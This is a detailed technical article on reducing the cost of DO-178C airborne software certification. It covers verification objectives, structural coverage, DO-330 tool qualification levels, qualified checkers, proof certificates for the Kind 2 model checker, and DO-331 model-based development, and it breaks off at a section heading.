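# Cutting the cost of DO-178C certification with qualified tools, models and formal proof

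## What DO-178C demands and where the money goes

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the standard aviation authorities use to accept software in civil aircraft. RTCA, a US non-profit, publishes it jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which issues the same text as ED-12C. Most of the cost of meeting the standard is verification, which means checking that each product of development is correct and agrees with the one before it. Companies have three main ways to lower that cost. They can use a tool the authority trusts enough that nobody has to check its output by hand. They can write the design as a model, verify the model and generate the code from it. Or they can replace some tests with mathematical proof that the code does what it should.

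The first DO-178 dates from 1982, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study NASA carried out for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). DO-178B, a complete rewrite, followed in 1992, and DO-178C is a much lighter revision of that. A joint committee of RTCA and EUROCAE, with members from industry and the authorities, worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) lists the members of one subgroup, which included engineers from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Eurocopter and Rockwell Collins as well as staff of NASA, the FAA and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

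DO-178C remains the main route to approval for commercial aerospace software, though it is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular still in force, accepts the standard as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness regulations. A company that chooses DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. A company with its own method therefore has to argue for that equivalence before it can save money.

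### Objectives and software levels

DO-178C lists numbered objectives that the applicant must show have been met, but it does not prescribe a programming language, design method or order of work. The number of objectives that apply depends on the software level, which engineers assign during the safety assessment of the aircraft system according to the worst effect a software failure could have. The examples below come from *Efficient Development of Airborne Software with SCADE Suite* (Camus and Dion, 2003), a white paper from the tool vendor Esterel Technologies.

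| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Several people could suffer injuries | 69 |
| C | Major | Flight management fails and the pilot takes over its work | 62 |
| D | Minor | The crew handles some communication with the ground manually | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | Entertainment features stop working | 0 |

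Among the levels that have objectives, the largest step is from D to C. At level D, the applicant mostly has to show that the high-level software requirements are correct and that the compiled program meets them. From level C upwards, the applicant must also verify the detailed design and the source code.

Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but they differ more in how many objectives require independence, meaning that the person who verifies an item cannot be the person who wrote it. Roughly thirty objectives require independence at level A, about twenty at level B and fewer than ten at level C.

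### One requirement on its way down

Suppose an aircraft must warn the crew with a light when it drifts off its selected altitude. That is a system requirement, and DO-178C takes it as given. A separate safety process determines whether the aircraft should have the light and whether the light is the right response to the hazard.

The software team first turns the system requirement into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. Here one of them might read: show the warning when the aircraft is more than 300 feet from the selected altitude while the autopilot is holding altitude, or when the pilot presses the test button. Reviewers then check it against a list of seven points, which Camus and Dion set out:

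- It complies with the system requirement.
- It is accurate, and consistent with the other requirements.
- It is compatible with the target computer, the one that will fly.
- Somebody could verify it.
- It follows the company's own standard for writing requirements.
- It has a recorded link to the system requirement.
- Its algorithm is accurate.

The next step is the design, which consists of the software architecture and the low-level requirements. The low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how low-level requirements at Airbus specify every function down to single procedure calls, traditionally in informal pseudo-code. Reviewers go through the same seven points again, this time comparing the low-level requirements with the high-level ones.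 They also review the architecture, including whether its partitions keep one part of the software from disturbing another.

The programmer then writes the source code. Reviewers check it against the low-level requirements, the architecture and the coding standard. They also look for faults specific to code, such as arithmetic overflow, uninitialised variables or a worst-case running time that is too long.

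Last, the team compiles and links the source code into executable object code and loads it onto the target computer. Brown, Delseny and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* that teams check everything down to the source code with reviews, which are qualitative judgements, and analyses, which somebody else could repeat with the same result. They check the executable object code with tests, which must show that it complies with the high-level and low-level requirements and is robust with respect to both.

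The team records links in both directions at every level, so an auditor can trace a system requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. Code that has no requirement is a problem even if it works, because nobody has assessed what it might do in flight.

### Tests, robustness and structural coverage

Testers must derive their tests from the requirements, not the code, because a tester who works out the expected result from the code is likely to repeat the programmer's mistake. For the altitude warning, a normal-range test might set the aircraft 400 feet off its altitude with the autopilot holding, and expect the light to come on. A robustness test supplies an abnormal input, such as an altimeter reading far above any height the aircraft can reach. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) notes that some users of DO-178B thought robustness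 tests were separate from requirements-based tests. DO-178C clarifies that robustness tests also need a requirement, so somebody has to specify what the software does with an impossible altitude.

The team tests single functions, the assembled software, and the software running in its target computer. It must then verify the testing itself. One analysis confirms that every requirement has tests, and another, called structural coverage analysis, measures how much of the code's structure those tests exercised.

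When tests leave some code unexecuted, the team must find out why. If a test is missing, the team writes it from the requirement. If a requirement is missing or inadequate, the team adds or corrects it and writes new tests. If the code is dead, meaning it can never run and is there by mistake, the team removes it. If the code is there on purpose but switched off in this configuration, the team must show that it cannot be switched on by accident.

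How finely the team measures depends on the software level. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also make every decision, such as the test in an "if" statement, come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC: the tests must show that each condition inside a decision affects the outcome on its own. The altitude warning might look like this in code:

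```
if test_button or (off_altitude and holding)
    then warning := on
    else warning := off
```

Two tests are enough for level B, one that turns the warning on and one that leaves it off. The first could simply press the button. In that case the part of the line about altitude would hardly have had a test at all, and if the programmer had written "not holding" for "holding", both tests might still pass. MC/DC needs four tests. The following set has the same pattern as one that Camus and Dion work through:

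| Test | Button pressed | Off altitude | Autopilot holding | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | Off |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | On |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | On |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the button, and the outcome changes, so the button matters independently. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the altitude, and tests 3 and 4 for the autopilot. A decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, against 2ⁿ for every combination. With ten conditions that is 11 tests instead of 1,024, which makes MC/DC feasible. It is still laborious, because each test has to come from a requirement and someone has to work out its expected result. Pothon adds that DO-178C slightly relaxed the definition. The older wording caused trouble when one variable appeared in two conditions of the same decision, since a tester cannot change one condition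 while keeping the other fixed.

Level A has two objectives that level B does not. One requires MC/DC, and the other requires the applicant to find and verify any instructions the compiler adds that correspond to nothing in the source code.

### Why this is expensive

By this point three lines of code have a high-level requirement, a low-level requirement and a place in the architecture, and reviewers have examined all of these as well as the code. The code also needs tests at several scales, and the tests need checking too. Brahmi and colleagues describe the traditional Airbus process for level A. Engineers read the informal low-level requirements, reinterpreted them, and derived the test scenarios and expected values entirely by hand. Other engineers then reviewed whether the reinterpretation was correct and whether the test scripts implemented it. The team did this for every C function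 or assembly routine, on the target hardware.

Camus and Dion argue that the expense comes from the way companies develop software, not from the standard. In a traditional project, people describe the same software four times, as system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and source code. Each rewriting can introduce errors, and much of the verification exists to catch them. The argument suited Esterel Technologies, which was selling a tool that removes some of the rewriting. It is only partly right, because DO-178C requires the applicant to show that each layer agrees with the one above, whoever or whatever produced it. There is still room to save, since applicants don't have to write the layers in ambiguous prose or compare them by eye.

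Errors in the specification also tend to surface late. In a traditional project, nobody can run the software until integration, and by then a misunderstanding in a high-level requirement has spread into the design, the code and the tests.

Changes are a recurring expense for as long as the aircraft is in service. Suppose the airline's pilots find 300 feet too generous and the manufacturer decides on 250. This changes one number in the code, but the number also appears in the high-level and low-level requirements, the test cases and their expected results. The FAA expects a change impact analysis to establish what the modification affects and what verification it requires, and the applicant must then carry out that verification. According to Camus and Dion, a change takes weeks in a traditional process.

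Few published figures exist for the total, and they measure different things. Brahmi and colleagues at Airbus wrote in 2018 that verification made up about 70% of development costs and that its share was rising. In *Testing or Formal Verification*, Moy and Ledinot (2013) cite an earlier publication's estimate that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development. At that upper limit, verification would be nearly 88% of the total. Camus and Dion cite up to 80% of the budget for level A. They also report that developing and testing 10,000 lines of level B software takes 16 person-years on average, which is 625 lines per person per year, or about three per working day.

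The Airbus figure deserves the most weight because it comes from a company that pays for the work and covers software from flight controls to maintenance functions. However, it is eight years old and comes from a paper arguing for a new process. The Esterel numbers came from a vendor in 2003 and are better used as an indication of scale than as a baseline for a budget. Still, all the figures point the same way, which matters considerably when choosing tools. If verification takes 70% of the cost, even a free tool that wrote all the code would save less than 30%, because the remainder also covers requirements and design. A tool that writes code saves much more if people no longer have to do the checking.

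The spending does appear to improve safety. Moy and Ledinot state that no fatalities were attributable to software that implemented its requirements wrongly between the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 and their writing in 2013. Their claim does not cover software that correctly implements a bad requirement, which is also outside the scope of the standard.

### The documents of December 2011

By the early 2000s companies had tools and methods that could take over some of this work, but DO-178B made it hard to have an authority accept their results as meeting a requirement (certification credit). According to Pothon, companies wanted a revision with better guidance on tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool can be trusted without checks on its output, because the existing guidance was needlessly difficult to apply and contained too little about tools themselves. They also wanted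 clear rules for developing software from models and a statement that formal methods, which analyse a mathematically defined model of the software, were acceptable. The committee aimed to provide all this "without raising the bar", since few people thought that DO-178B was too lenient.

Of the three, formal proof was the hardest to get credit for. DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative, and Joyce notes that it was entirely up to the applicant to convince the authority. One user complained to the committee that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. The wording of the objectives was another obstacle. As Brown and colleagues point out, DO-178B envisaged only testing as a means of verifying executable object code, so a company could prove a function correct for every possible input and still have to test it. Airbus did obtain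 credit for formal methods on the A380, but by Joyce's account persuading the authorities was apparently not easy, which might reasonably have deterred smaller companies from trying.

RTCA's DO-178C and its companion documents are all dated 13 December 2011. DO-178C kept most of DO-178B's text. DO-330 covers tool qualification and defines five levels of strictness. It is a stand-alone document with its own complete set of objectives, though people often count it among the supplements. The committee wrote it so that other industries, such as space, automotive or medical devices, could use it too. The supplements are DO-331 on models, DO-332 on object-oriented programming and DO-333 on formal methods. Each one adds, changes or removes DO-178C objectives for a particular technique, and an applicant can use it only together with DO-178C. DO-333 allows proof to replace some of the tests, although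 some testing always remains. Companies with sound DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software, under conditions that the FAA sets out in its circular. If those processes involve models or formal methods, the FAA must already have accepted them on an earlier certified project, so a company that is new to proof has to move to DO-178C and DO-333.

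## Deciding whether a tool must be qualified, and how strictly

A company that wants to save money with a tool must first agree with the certification authority on whether the tool needs qualification and how strict that qualification must be. It gives its answers in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, where it explains how it will comply with DO-178C. The answers matter because the number of objectives ranges from 14 at the least demanding of the five tool qualification levels (TQLs) to 76 at the most demanding.

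### Does anyone check the output?

Section 12.2 of DO-178C requires qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates an activity of the standard and nobody verifies the tool's output. An editor that completes a programmer's lines may insert a mistake, but it needs no qualification because reviewers read the finished code and testers run it. A program that checks code against the company's coding standard needs qualification if reviewers stop checking this themselves. Zhou, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Airborne software tool qualification analysis and application based on DO-330*, cite an FAA order with a useful version of the rule: a tool needs qualification if its result is the only evidence that the software meets an objective.

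The same tool can need qualification in one project and not in another. *DO-330/ED-215*, a guide to the tool standard (Pothon, 2013), gives the example of an emulator, which imitates the aircraft's computer on another machine. A team may run tests on an unqualified emulator if those tests don't count as evidence that the program is compatible with the real computer. If they do count, the emulator needs TQL-5, the lightest level. The team can qualify it by running a representative set of tests on both the emulator and the real computer and comparing the results.

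### Three criteria and five levels

If the tool does need qualification, the applicant compares its intended use with three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates some verification and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing other activities.
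- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, and the applicant claims credit only for the check that the tool performs.

The criterion and the software level together determine the TQL. Level E has no objectives, so it does not appear.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and other activities are dropped | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
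| Criterion 3: could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criterion 2 exists because DO-178C relies on several layers of verification, which Pothon calls filters. An error that slips past a review may still make a test fail. If a tool replaces one filter and the others stay in place, they may catch what the tool misses. If the applicant also uses the tool's result to remove another filter, an error the tool misses is more likely to reach the aircraft. DO-178C therefore requires more confidence in such a tool, though only at levels A and B.

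On a level A project, a code generator that turns a model into C code meets criterion 1 if nobody reviews the code against the model, so it needs TQL-1. Pothon describes code generators, and similar programs that generate configuration files or parameter data, as the main and perhaps the only example of this criterion.

A coverage analyser records which parts of the code the tests executed. If it wrongly reports a line as executed, a missing test may go unnoticed. The analyser does not produce any of the airborne software, and the applicant claims nothing beyond the coverage measurement, so it meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5.

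A proof tool can fall under criterion 2 or 3, depending on what the applicant claims for it. If engineers use it instead of a review to show that source code meets its low-level requirements, criterion 3 applies and TQL-5 is enough. If they also use the proofs to drop unit tests of the compiled program, criterion 2 applies and the tool needs TQL-4. Zhou and colleagues describe the same shift for a source code analyser, which moves to criterion 2 once the applicant says that it finds a certain type of error and drops the tests for that type.

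Companies normally leave compilers unqualified, even though a compiler produces the program that flies and so seems to call for TQL-1. Testers run the compiled program against its requirements, and at level A somebody also examines any instructions the compiler added. These checks cover the compiler's output, so the procedure ends at the first question. This changes when proofs about the source code replace the tests, because the tests were also checking the compiler.

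Criteria 2 and 3 are easy to confuse because they differ in what the applicant claims, not in what the tool does. Zhou and colleagues put a test tool that their project team built for a weather radar transceiver on a large aircraft under criterion 2, but they justified this with the wording of criterion 3, that the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use. The choice made no difference because the radar software was level C, where both criteria lead to TQL-5. At level A, criterion 2 would have meant 38 objectives instead of 14. The authority is likely to notice a wrong TQL, because the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) tells the agency's own engineers to confirm that the developer has assigned the right one.

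Pothon sets out three options for an applicant who cannot reach TQL-4. The applicant can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and keep the activities it had hoped to drop. If the tool is a commercial product and the vendor won't supply the missing data, the applicant can produce the data itself. It can also start at TQL-5 and record what happens in use. If the other verification activities never find an error, the applicant can use that history to argue for TQL-4 and then drop those activities.

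### What the older rules left unclear

DO-178B divided tools into development tools and verification tools. A development tool had to satisfy the same objectives as the airborne software, while a verification tool only had to comply with its operational requirements under normal conditions. A proof tool that replaced testing could therefore qualify under the same light requirements as a program that checks indentation.

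DO-178B was also vague about what a tool's requirements were. According to Pothon, it treated the tool operational requirements as equivalent to software requirements in one passage and to system requirements in another, so a company could reasonably be unsure how detailed to make them.

The change can require companies to requalify older tools. When an applicant upgrades software approved under DO-178B and wants to declare it equivalent to DO-178C, EASA lets a verification tool keep its old qualification process if TQL-5 is enough, but the applicant must requalify the tool if the new rules call for TQL-4. A development tool can continue under the old process if its former software level matches or exceeds the TQL it now needs.

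### What each level requires

DO-330 divides the work between the tool's user, the team that develops the airborne software, and the tool's maker, which may be a vendor or another department. The work starts with the tool operational requirements, which state what the tool needs to do in the user's process. The maker refines these into tool requirements, which must describe every function the tool has, even though the operational requirements can leave out functions the user doesn't need.

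Zhou and colleagues give the number of objectives at each level, grouped here by type of work:

| Objectives concerning | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the tool in the project | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Planning the tool's development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Developing the tool | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Reviewing its requirements, design and code | 27 | 27 | 24 | 9 | 0 |
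| Testing it and checking the tests | 13 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Configuration management, quality assurance, contact with the authority | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Total | 76 | 74 | 70 | 38 | 14 |
| Of these, with independence | 35 | 22 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

At TQL-1 the maker develops the tool much as if it were level A software, which has 71 objectives. The maker writes plans and standards, reviews the requirements, design and code, tests the tool, and measures the structural coverage of the tool's own code. The tests must include abnormal conditions. A faulty tool is dangerous if it produces a plausible wrong result instead of stopping with an error message, so the maker must identify in the tool requirements the ways it can fail and define a response to each. Only TQL-1 requires the maker to show that tests exercise the tool's links to external components, such as the operating system's routines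 for files and memory.

TQL-2 has almost as many objectives as TQL-1 but requires much less independence, and TQL-3 requires hardly any. At TQL-4 the number of objectives falls by nearly half. The tool's maker no longer has to review its source code, but must still document all the tool's functions, give some detail on its architecture and verify that it meets the tool requirements.

At TQL-5, nobody has to examine the tool's internals. The user writes the operational requirements, shows that they are complete enough for the credit claimed, installs the tool where it will run and tests it there against them. Pothon stresses that a company can do all this without any development data from the vendor. One objective is awkward without data from the vendor, because the user must analyse how the tool's known problems affect its intended use, and the vendor is the one who knows about them.

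TQL-5 also reduces paperwork because it does not require a separate tool qualification plan, according to FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), a note from a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE. The applicant must instead use its certification plan to give an overview of the tool and its interfaces, list the qualification data it will produce, state who is responsible for what, and describe anything unusual that could affect qualification.

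Even so, TQL-5 can involve a fair amount of work. The radar tool that Zhou and colleagues describe sends messages to the software under test over a fibre-optic link and captures the replies, which testers previously did by hand. The team wrote operational requirements covering the tool's functions, installation, failure modes and abnormal inputs. It tested the tool with automated scripts and reviewed the results manually. It also planned an analysis to confirm that unused Windows library functions could not corrupt the tool's output. Some of the work was voluntary, such as writing a separate qualification plan and applying change control to data that did not require it.

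For commercial tools, DO-330 suggests dividing the work between vendor and customer. The vendor cannot know each customer's process, so it writes its own version of the operational requirements and does all the work of developing the tool and verifying it against them. The customer adds its needs and restrictions, installs the tool, validates it and deals with the certification authority. Each side handles its own share of planning, configuration management and quality assurance. Vendors sell their share of the evidence as a qualification kit. Rapita Systems, which sells such kits, advises customers to check what a kit covers, since vendors generally don't qualify every feature of a tool.

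A tool maker may want to use other tools for this work, and those may need to be qualified too. DO-330 keeps the requirements from growing with each added tool. A second tool that could insert an error into the first needs the same TQL as the first, but TQL-5 is enough for one that could only miss an error, even if its result replaces other activities.

### What drives the cost

Zhou and colleagues repeat an estimate from a 2021 survey that qualification at TQL-4 or stricter costs three to ten times as much as at TQL-5, which they say is why few tools reach those levels in practice. The range is consistent with the number of objectives, since TQL-4 has 2.7 times as many as TQL-5, and TQL-1 has 5.4 times as many, with far more independence. But the estimate is second-hand and gives no amount of money or labour, so a company planning a budget needs a quotation for the qualification kit and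 its own estimate of the user's share.

A company also has to pay some of the cost again for each project, because a tool is qualified only for a particular use on a particular system, as stated in that system's certification plan. Pothon explains that an applicant can reuse earlier evidence unchanged only if the tool's version, operational requirements and environment are the same and the TQL is no higher than before. Otherwise, the applicant has to analyze what the change affects.

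A change to the host machine is easier to handle than a change to the tool. A company that upgrades its workstations may be able to manage without the tool's maker, by showing that the maker's test environment still represents the new one and working out which of its own checks to repeat. A new version of the tool can require the maker to verify it again. According to the FAA's guide, different options for a code generator may change the code it produces, so the applicant must analyse their effect.

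These rules suit a tool that stays the same for years but are burdensome for one that improves quickly. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool for verifying software, calls this tension acute because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. A company can keep using an old version, but it then misses the improvements.

The number of contexts can also grow quickly. A project that uses five qualified tools, each with four sets of options, on three kinds of machine has 60 combinations to document and test. Brahmi and colleagues describe this problem at Airbus, where each context included the user's settings, the processor, the operating system and the libraries. Engineers had to repeat all the qualification procedures in every context, and many procedures were at least partly manual. Because of the restrictions on host machines, Airbus also had to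 maintain or virtualise obsolete computers for older projects, or else pay for costly migrations.

In Airbus's newer process, Optimases, the program that manages development, also manages tool qualification. When a step needs a qualified tool with certain options on a certain machine, Optimases checks whether the tool is already qualified for that combination. If it isn't, Optimases starts the qualification tests automatically. Airbus can therefore run the process on a cloud of different machines instead of a few carefully preserved ones.

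This makes repetition easy, but it relies on tests that need no human judgement, and somebody still has to write the requirements and tests the first time. It probably helps most at TQL-5, where testing in the user's environment makes up much of the work. At stricter levels, the tests can't replace reviews of a new version's design. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues expected significant savings on qualification but had no definite productivity figures for the whole process.

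### Qualifying a checker instead

A company can also avoid repeatedly qualifying a complicated tool by leaving it unqualified and instead qualifying a simpler program that checks its output. If the output passes the check, it doesn't matter how the first tool produced it.

On a level A project, a code generator whose output nobody checks must be qualified to TQL-1, which has 76 objectives. A tool that compares the generated code with the model produces none of the airborne software, so it needs only TQL-5 if it replaces the code review, or TQL-4 if the applicant also uses its result to drop tests. With this check in place, the generator does not need to be qualified, so its maker can fix bugs and add features without requalifying it. SCADE's generator, by contrast, is qualified.

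MathWorks uses a checker for Simulink, its widely used modelling software. Embedded Coder generates C code from a Simulink model, and Simulink Code Inspector compares the code with the model and reports whatever it can't match. The inspector supports only part of what Simulink allows, so engineers must either keep their models within that part or review the remaining code themselves.

*Efficient and Trustworthy Tool Qualification for Model-Based Testing Tools* (Brauer, Peleska and Schulze, 2012) applies a similar idea to a program that generates tests from a model. It bases its argument for qualification on detecting errors, so there is no need to qualify the most complicated parts, such as the solver that searches for suitable test data.

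DO-330 discusses the arrangement in an appendix of frequently asked questions. Pothon lists the points an applicant has to consider:

- whether the checker covers all the verification objectives that apply to the unqualified tool's output
- whether the checker's configuration and setup are right
- whether a single mistake could affect both tools
- whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the checker while it runs

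The first point limits the savings. A checker that compares code with a model may not cover worst-case running time, so the team must still analyse that separately. The third point is harder to settle. If the same people wrote the generator and the checker and misunderstood how a block in the model should behave, the generator will produce the wrong code and the checker will accept it. Separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches all reduce this risk, but shared software libraries bring some of it back.

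The company or its vendor must pay a large sum in advance to qualify a generator, and an error that qualification misses can go into every program the generator produces. A checker costs less at first, but the team must run it on every result and investigate every rejection, including false alarms. The checker can also miss errors that it shares with the generator.

A verification tool, however, may itself need only TQL-5, in which case adding a checker doesn't reduce the number of objectives. The checker can still provide better evidence, because it examines every result the tool produces on the real project. Qualification tests at TQL-5 only try the tool on some examples, and the applicant has to assume that it will work as well on the project itself.

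### Proof certificates

The best-documented example is Kind 2, a model checker developed at the University of Iowa. A model checker tries to establish whether a property holds in every state a model can reach. If the property fails, the tool returns a sequence of steps leading to the failure, which an engineer can replay. When the property holds, most model checkers report success without giving evidence the user can check. Certification needs that evidence, because success is the result for which the applicant wants credit.

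Formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned a study in 2014, with encouragement from the FAA. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, Rockwell Collins led the work and the University of Iowa provided research expertise. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2 and investigates whether a company could qualify a small proof checker instead. The simulation shows how to assemble the evidence, but not whether an authority would accept it.

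Mebsout and Tinelli, in *Proof Certificates for SMT-based Model Checkers for Infinite-state Systems*, explain how the checker route works. Kind 2 produces a certificate with each successful result, which lets another program confirm the result without repeating the search. The certificates are based on induction, which proves that a property always holds by showing that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

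Simple induction often fails even when the property is true. For example, if a counter *n* starts at 1 and grows by *s* at every step, where *s* also starts at 1 and never changes, then *n* stays positive. But induction can't prove "*n* > 0" on its own, because the state *n* = 1, *s* = −5 satisfies it and the next state, *n* = −4, does not. The system can never reach a state where *s* = −5, but the proof has to exclude such states explicitly. Induction succeeds with the stronger property "*n* > 0 and *s* > 0", which excludes them.

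Finding the stronger statement is the hard part, and Kind 2 runs several search methods at once to do it. Checking the statement is much easier. Write *I*(*x*) for "*x* is a starting state", *T*(*x*, *x*′) for "the system can go from *x* to *x*′ in one step", *P* for the property and *φ* for the stronger statement. The checker has to confirm three things:

1. *I*(*x*) implies *φ*(*x*), so *φ* holds at the start.
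2. *φ*(*x*) and *T*(*x*, *x*′) together imply *φ*(*x*′), so every step preserves *φ*.
3. *φ*(*x*) implies *P*(*x*), so the property holds wherever *φ* does.

In general, the certificate is a pair (*k*, *φ*). The second check assumes that *φ* holds in *k* consecutive states, so the first check must cover the first *k* states of every run. The counter needs only *k* = 1. Checking time grows roughly with the square of *k*, so Kind 2 tries to reduce *k* and then removes unnecessary parts of *φ*. In one benchmark it removed 236 of 243 auxiliary statements.

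Kind 2 passes the three checks to CVC4, a solver for logical formulas that involve arithmetic. CVC4 is itself complicated, so it too has to write out a proof, which a much simpler program, the LFSC checker, verifies. The LFSC checker consists of 5,300 lines of C++ and uses 444 lines of logical rules. A company would have to trust the LFSC checker and these rules instead of the model checker and the solver.

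The certificate also depends on Kind 2 correctly translating the model into logic from Lustre, the language engineers write it in. If the translation is wrong, the certificate is a valid proof about the wrong system. Mebsout and Tinelli therefore translate the model a second time with JKind, which a different team at Rockwell Collins wrote in a different programming language. Kind 2 then proves that, for the same inputs, the two translations always agree on whether the property holds, and it issues a certificate for that proof too. This still relies on the assumption that the two translators don't have the same defect.

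The experiments used models with properties that Kind 2 could prove within five minutes. The tools could also generate and check a full proof of the property for about 80% of these models, or about 60% with the translation included. Most failures came from limits in CVC4's ability to produce proofs. The whole chain took up to roughly ten times as long as proving the property alone, which is usually acceptable if a proof takes minutes and the alternative is weeks of an engineer's time. For models without a checked proof, the applicant would have to qualify Kind 2 or verify the property another way.

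The proofs could also contain unjustified steps, because where CVC4 could not yet justify a step, it could insert a rule that let it derive any formula. Mebsout and Tinelli describe this as a temporary limitation. An applicant would have to make sure that no certificate used the rule, since a checker that accepts it provides no assurance about that step.

Checking can take much less time in other settings. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that checking certificates in a competition for hardware model checkers took only a fraction of the total verification time. Circuits are simpler than models with unbounded numbers, so the result may not carry over to avionics software, but it suggests that the tenfold slowdown is not inherent in the method.

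A company could instead prove the model checker itself correct, as researchers have done for some compilers. Results would then need no certificates, and the tool would run at nearly full speed. Mebsout and Tinelli argue against this for model checkers because the initial effort is enormous and any modification means redoing proofs. With certificates, developers can rewrite the search methods without changing the qualified checker, as long as the certificate format stays the same.

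Qualification by either route also leaves open whether the tool's method is sound. Tests can show that a tool meets its requirements, but if those requirements describe a faulty method of proof, the tool will pass and still give wrong answers. The summary of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, notes that applicants must provide evidence of soundness and that most practising engineers don't understand the concept well. The problem grows when one formal tool's output becomes another's input, because each may rely on assumptions that the other doesn't guarantee. Bush, Oglesby and colleagues examined such chains in *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, a companion study for NASA, along with theoretical soundness problems in three categories of formal tools. Treating the risks of a chain as a separate subject is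 sensible, since a company could qualify every tool in it and still have mismatched assumptions between two of them.

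## Writing the design as a model and checking the model

A team that writes its software design as a model, instead of prose or pseudo-code, can run the design before writing any code. The rules for getting certification credit this way are in RTCA's *Model-Based Development and Verification Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-331, which is still the current edition. *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*, a guide from the programming-tool maker AdaCore, describes the advice on credit for simulation as the supplement's main added value.

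### Two types of model

MBAC's *DO-331 解説書* (2024), a guide from a Japanese aviation consortium, defines a model as an abstract representation of certain aspects of a system. Engineers use it for analysis, verification, simulation, code generation or a combination of these, and it must be unambiguous however abstract it is. Block diagrams in Simulink or SCADE can qualify, as can diagrams in UML and SysML, two standard notations for software and systems. Source code does not count as a model. Lionne (2011), who co-chaired the group that drafted DO-331, writes in *DO-178C / ED-12C Model Based Supplement* that the supplement applies to any model that defines part of the software, even if the system team drew it.

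DO-331 distinguishes two types of model. A specification model expresses high-level requirements for the software's functions, performance, interfaces and safety characteristics. It leaves out internal data structures, data flow and control flow. A design model contains these, along with the low-level requirements, the architecture and the algorithms. Any model from which a tool generates source code is a design model.

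In *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011), a proposed memorandum that predates DO-331 and uses slightly different terms, EASA warned applicants that it would treat a model containing any design details as a design.

A model also needs higher-level requirements, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it is right. Suppose a warning light should turn red when the aircraft is more than 1,000 feet from its selected altitude, but an engineer enters 100 feet in the model by mistake. If the model is the only statement of what the light should do, simulation will not reveal the mistake, because the light will turn red at 100 feet as the model specifies. EASA wanted these requirements to take a different form from the model, such as text when the model is a block diagram.

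For the same reason, one model cannot be both types at once. DO-178C requires the team to show that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, and if both were the same model, the team would be comparing it with itself.

### Five arrangements

DO-331 gives five examples of where models can fit into a project, though it permits others:

| Arrangement | High-level requirements | Low-level requirements and architecture |
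|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text | Design model |
| 2 | Specification model | Design model |
| 3 | Specification model | Text |
| 4 | One design model covers both levels, and the software team writes it | (same model) |
| 5 | One design model covers both levels, and the system team writes it | (same model) |

Arrangement 1 changes the least. Reviewers check the textual high-level requirements as before and then apply the usual design objectives to the model. In arrangements 2 and 3, the objectives for high-level requirements apply to the specification model.

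In arrangements 4 and 5, a single design model replaces both levels of software requirements. The system-level requirements above the model then serve as the high-level requirements. Under EASA's 2011 memorandum, the applicant validates these requirements according to ARP4754, the standard for aircraft systems, instead of reviewing them as software requirements. Testers check the compiled program against both the system-level requirements and the model.

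DO-331 adds three objectives for a team that uses simulation to verify a design model. The simulation cases, the procedures for running them, and the results must all be correct, and the team must explain any discrepancies in the results. DO-331 repeats these objectives for a team that uses simulation to support its tests of the compiled program.

The team must also write a standard for its models. Lionne lists what this covers, including the syntax and meaning of the notation, limits on complexity, and ways to identify and trace requirements. The team has to mark any model elements that don't represent a requirement. MBAC notes that the code review must then also confirm that no source code traces back to these elements.

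### Review, simulation and model coverage

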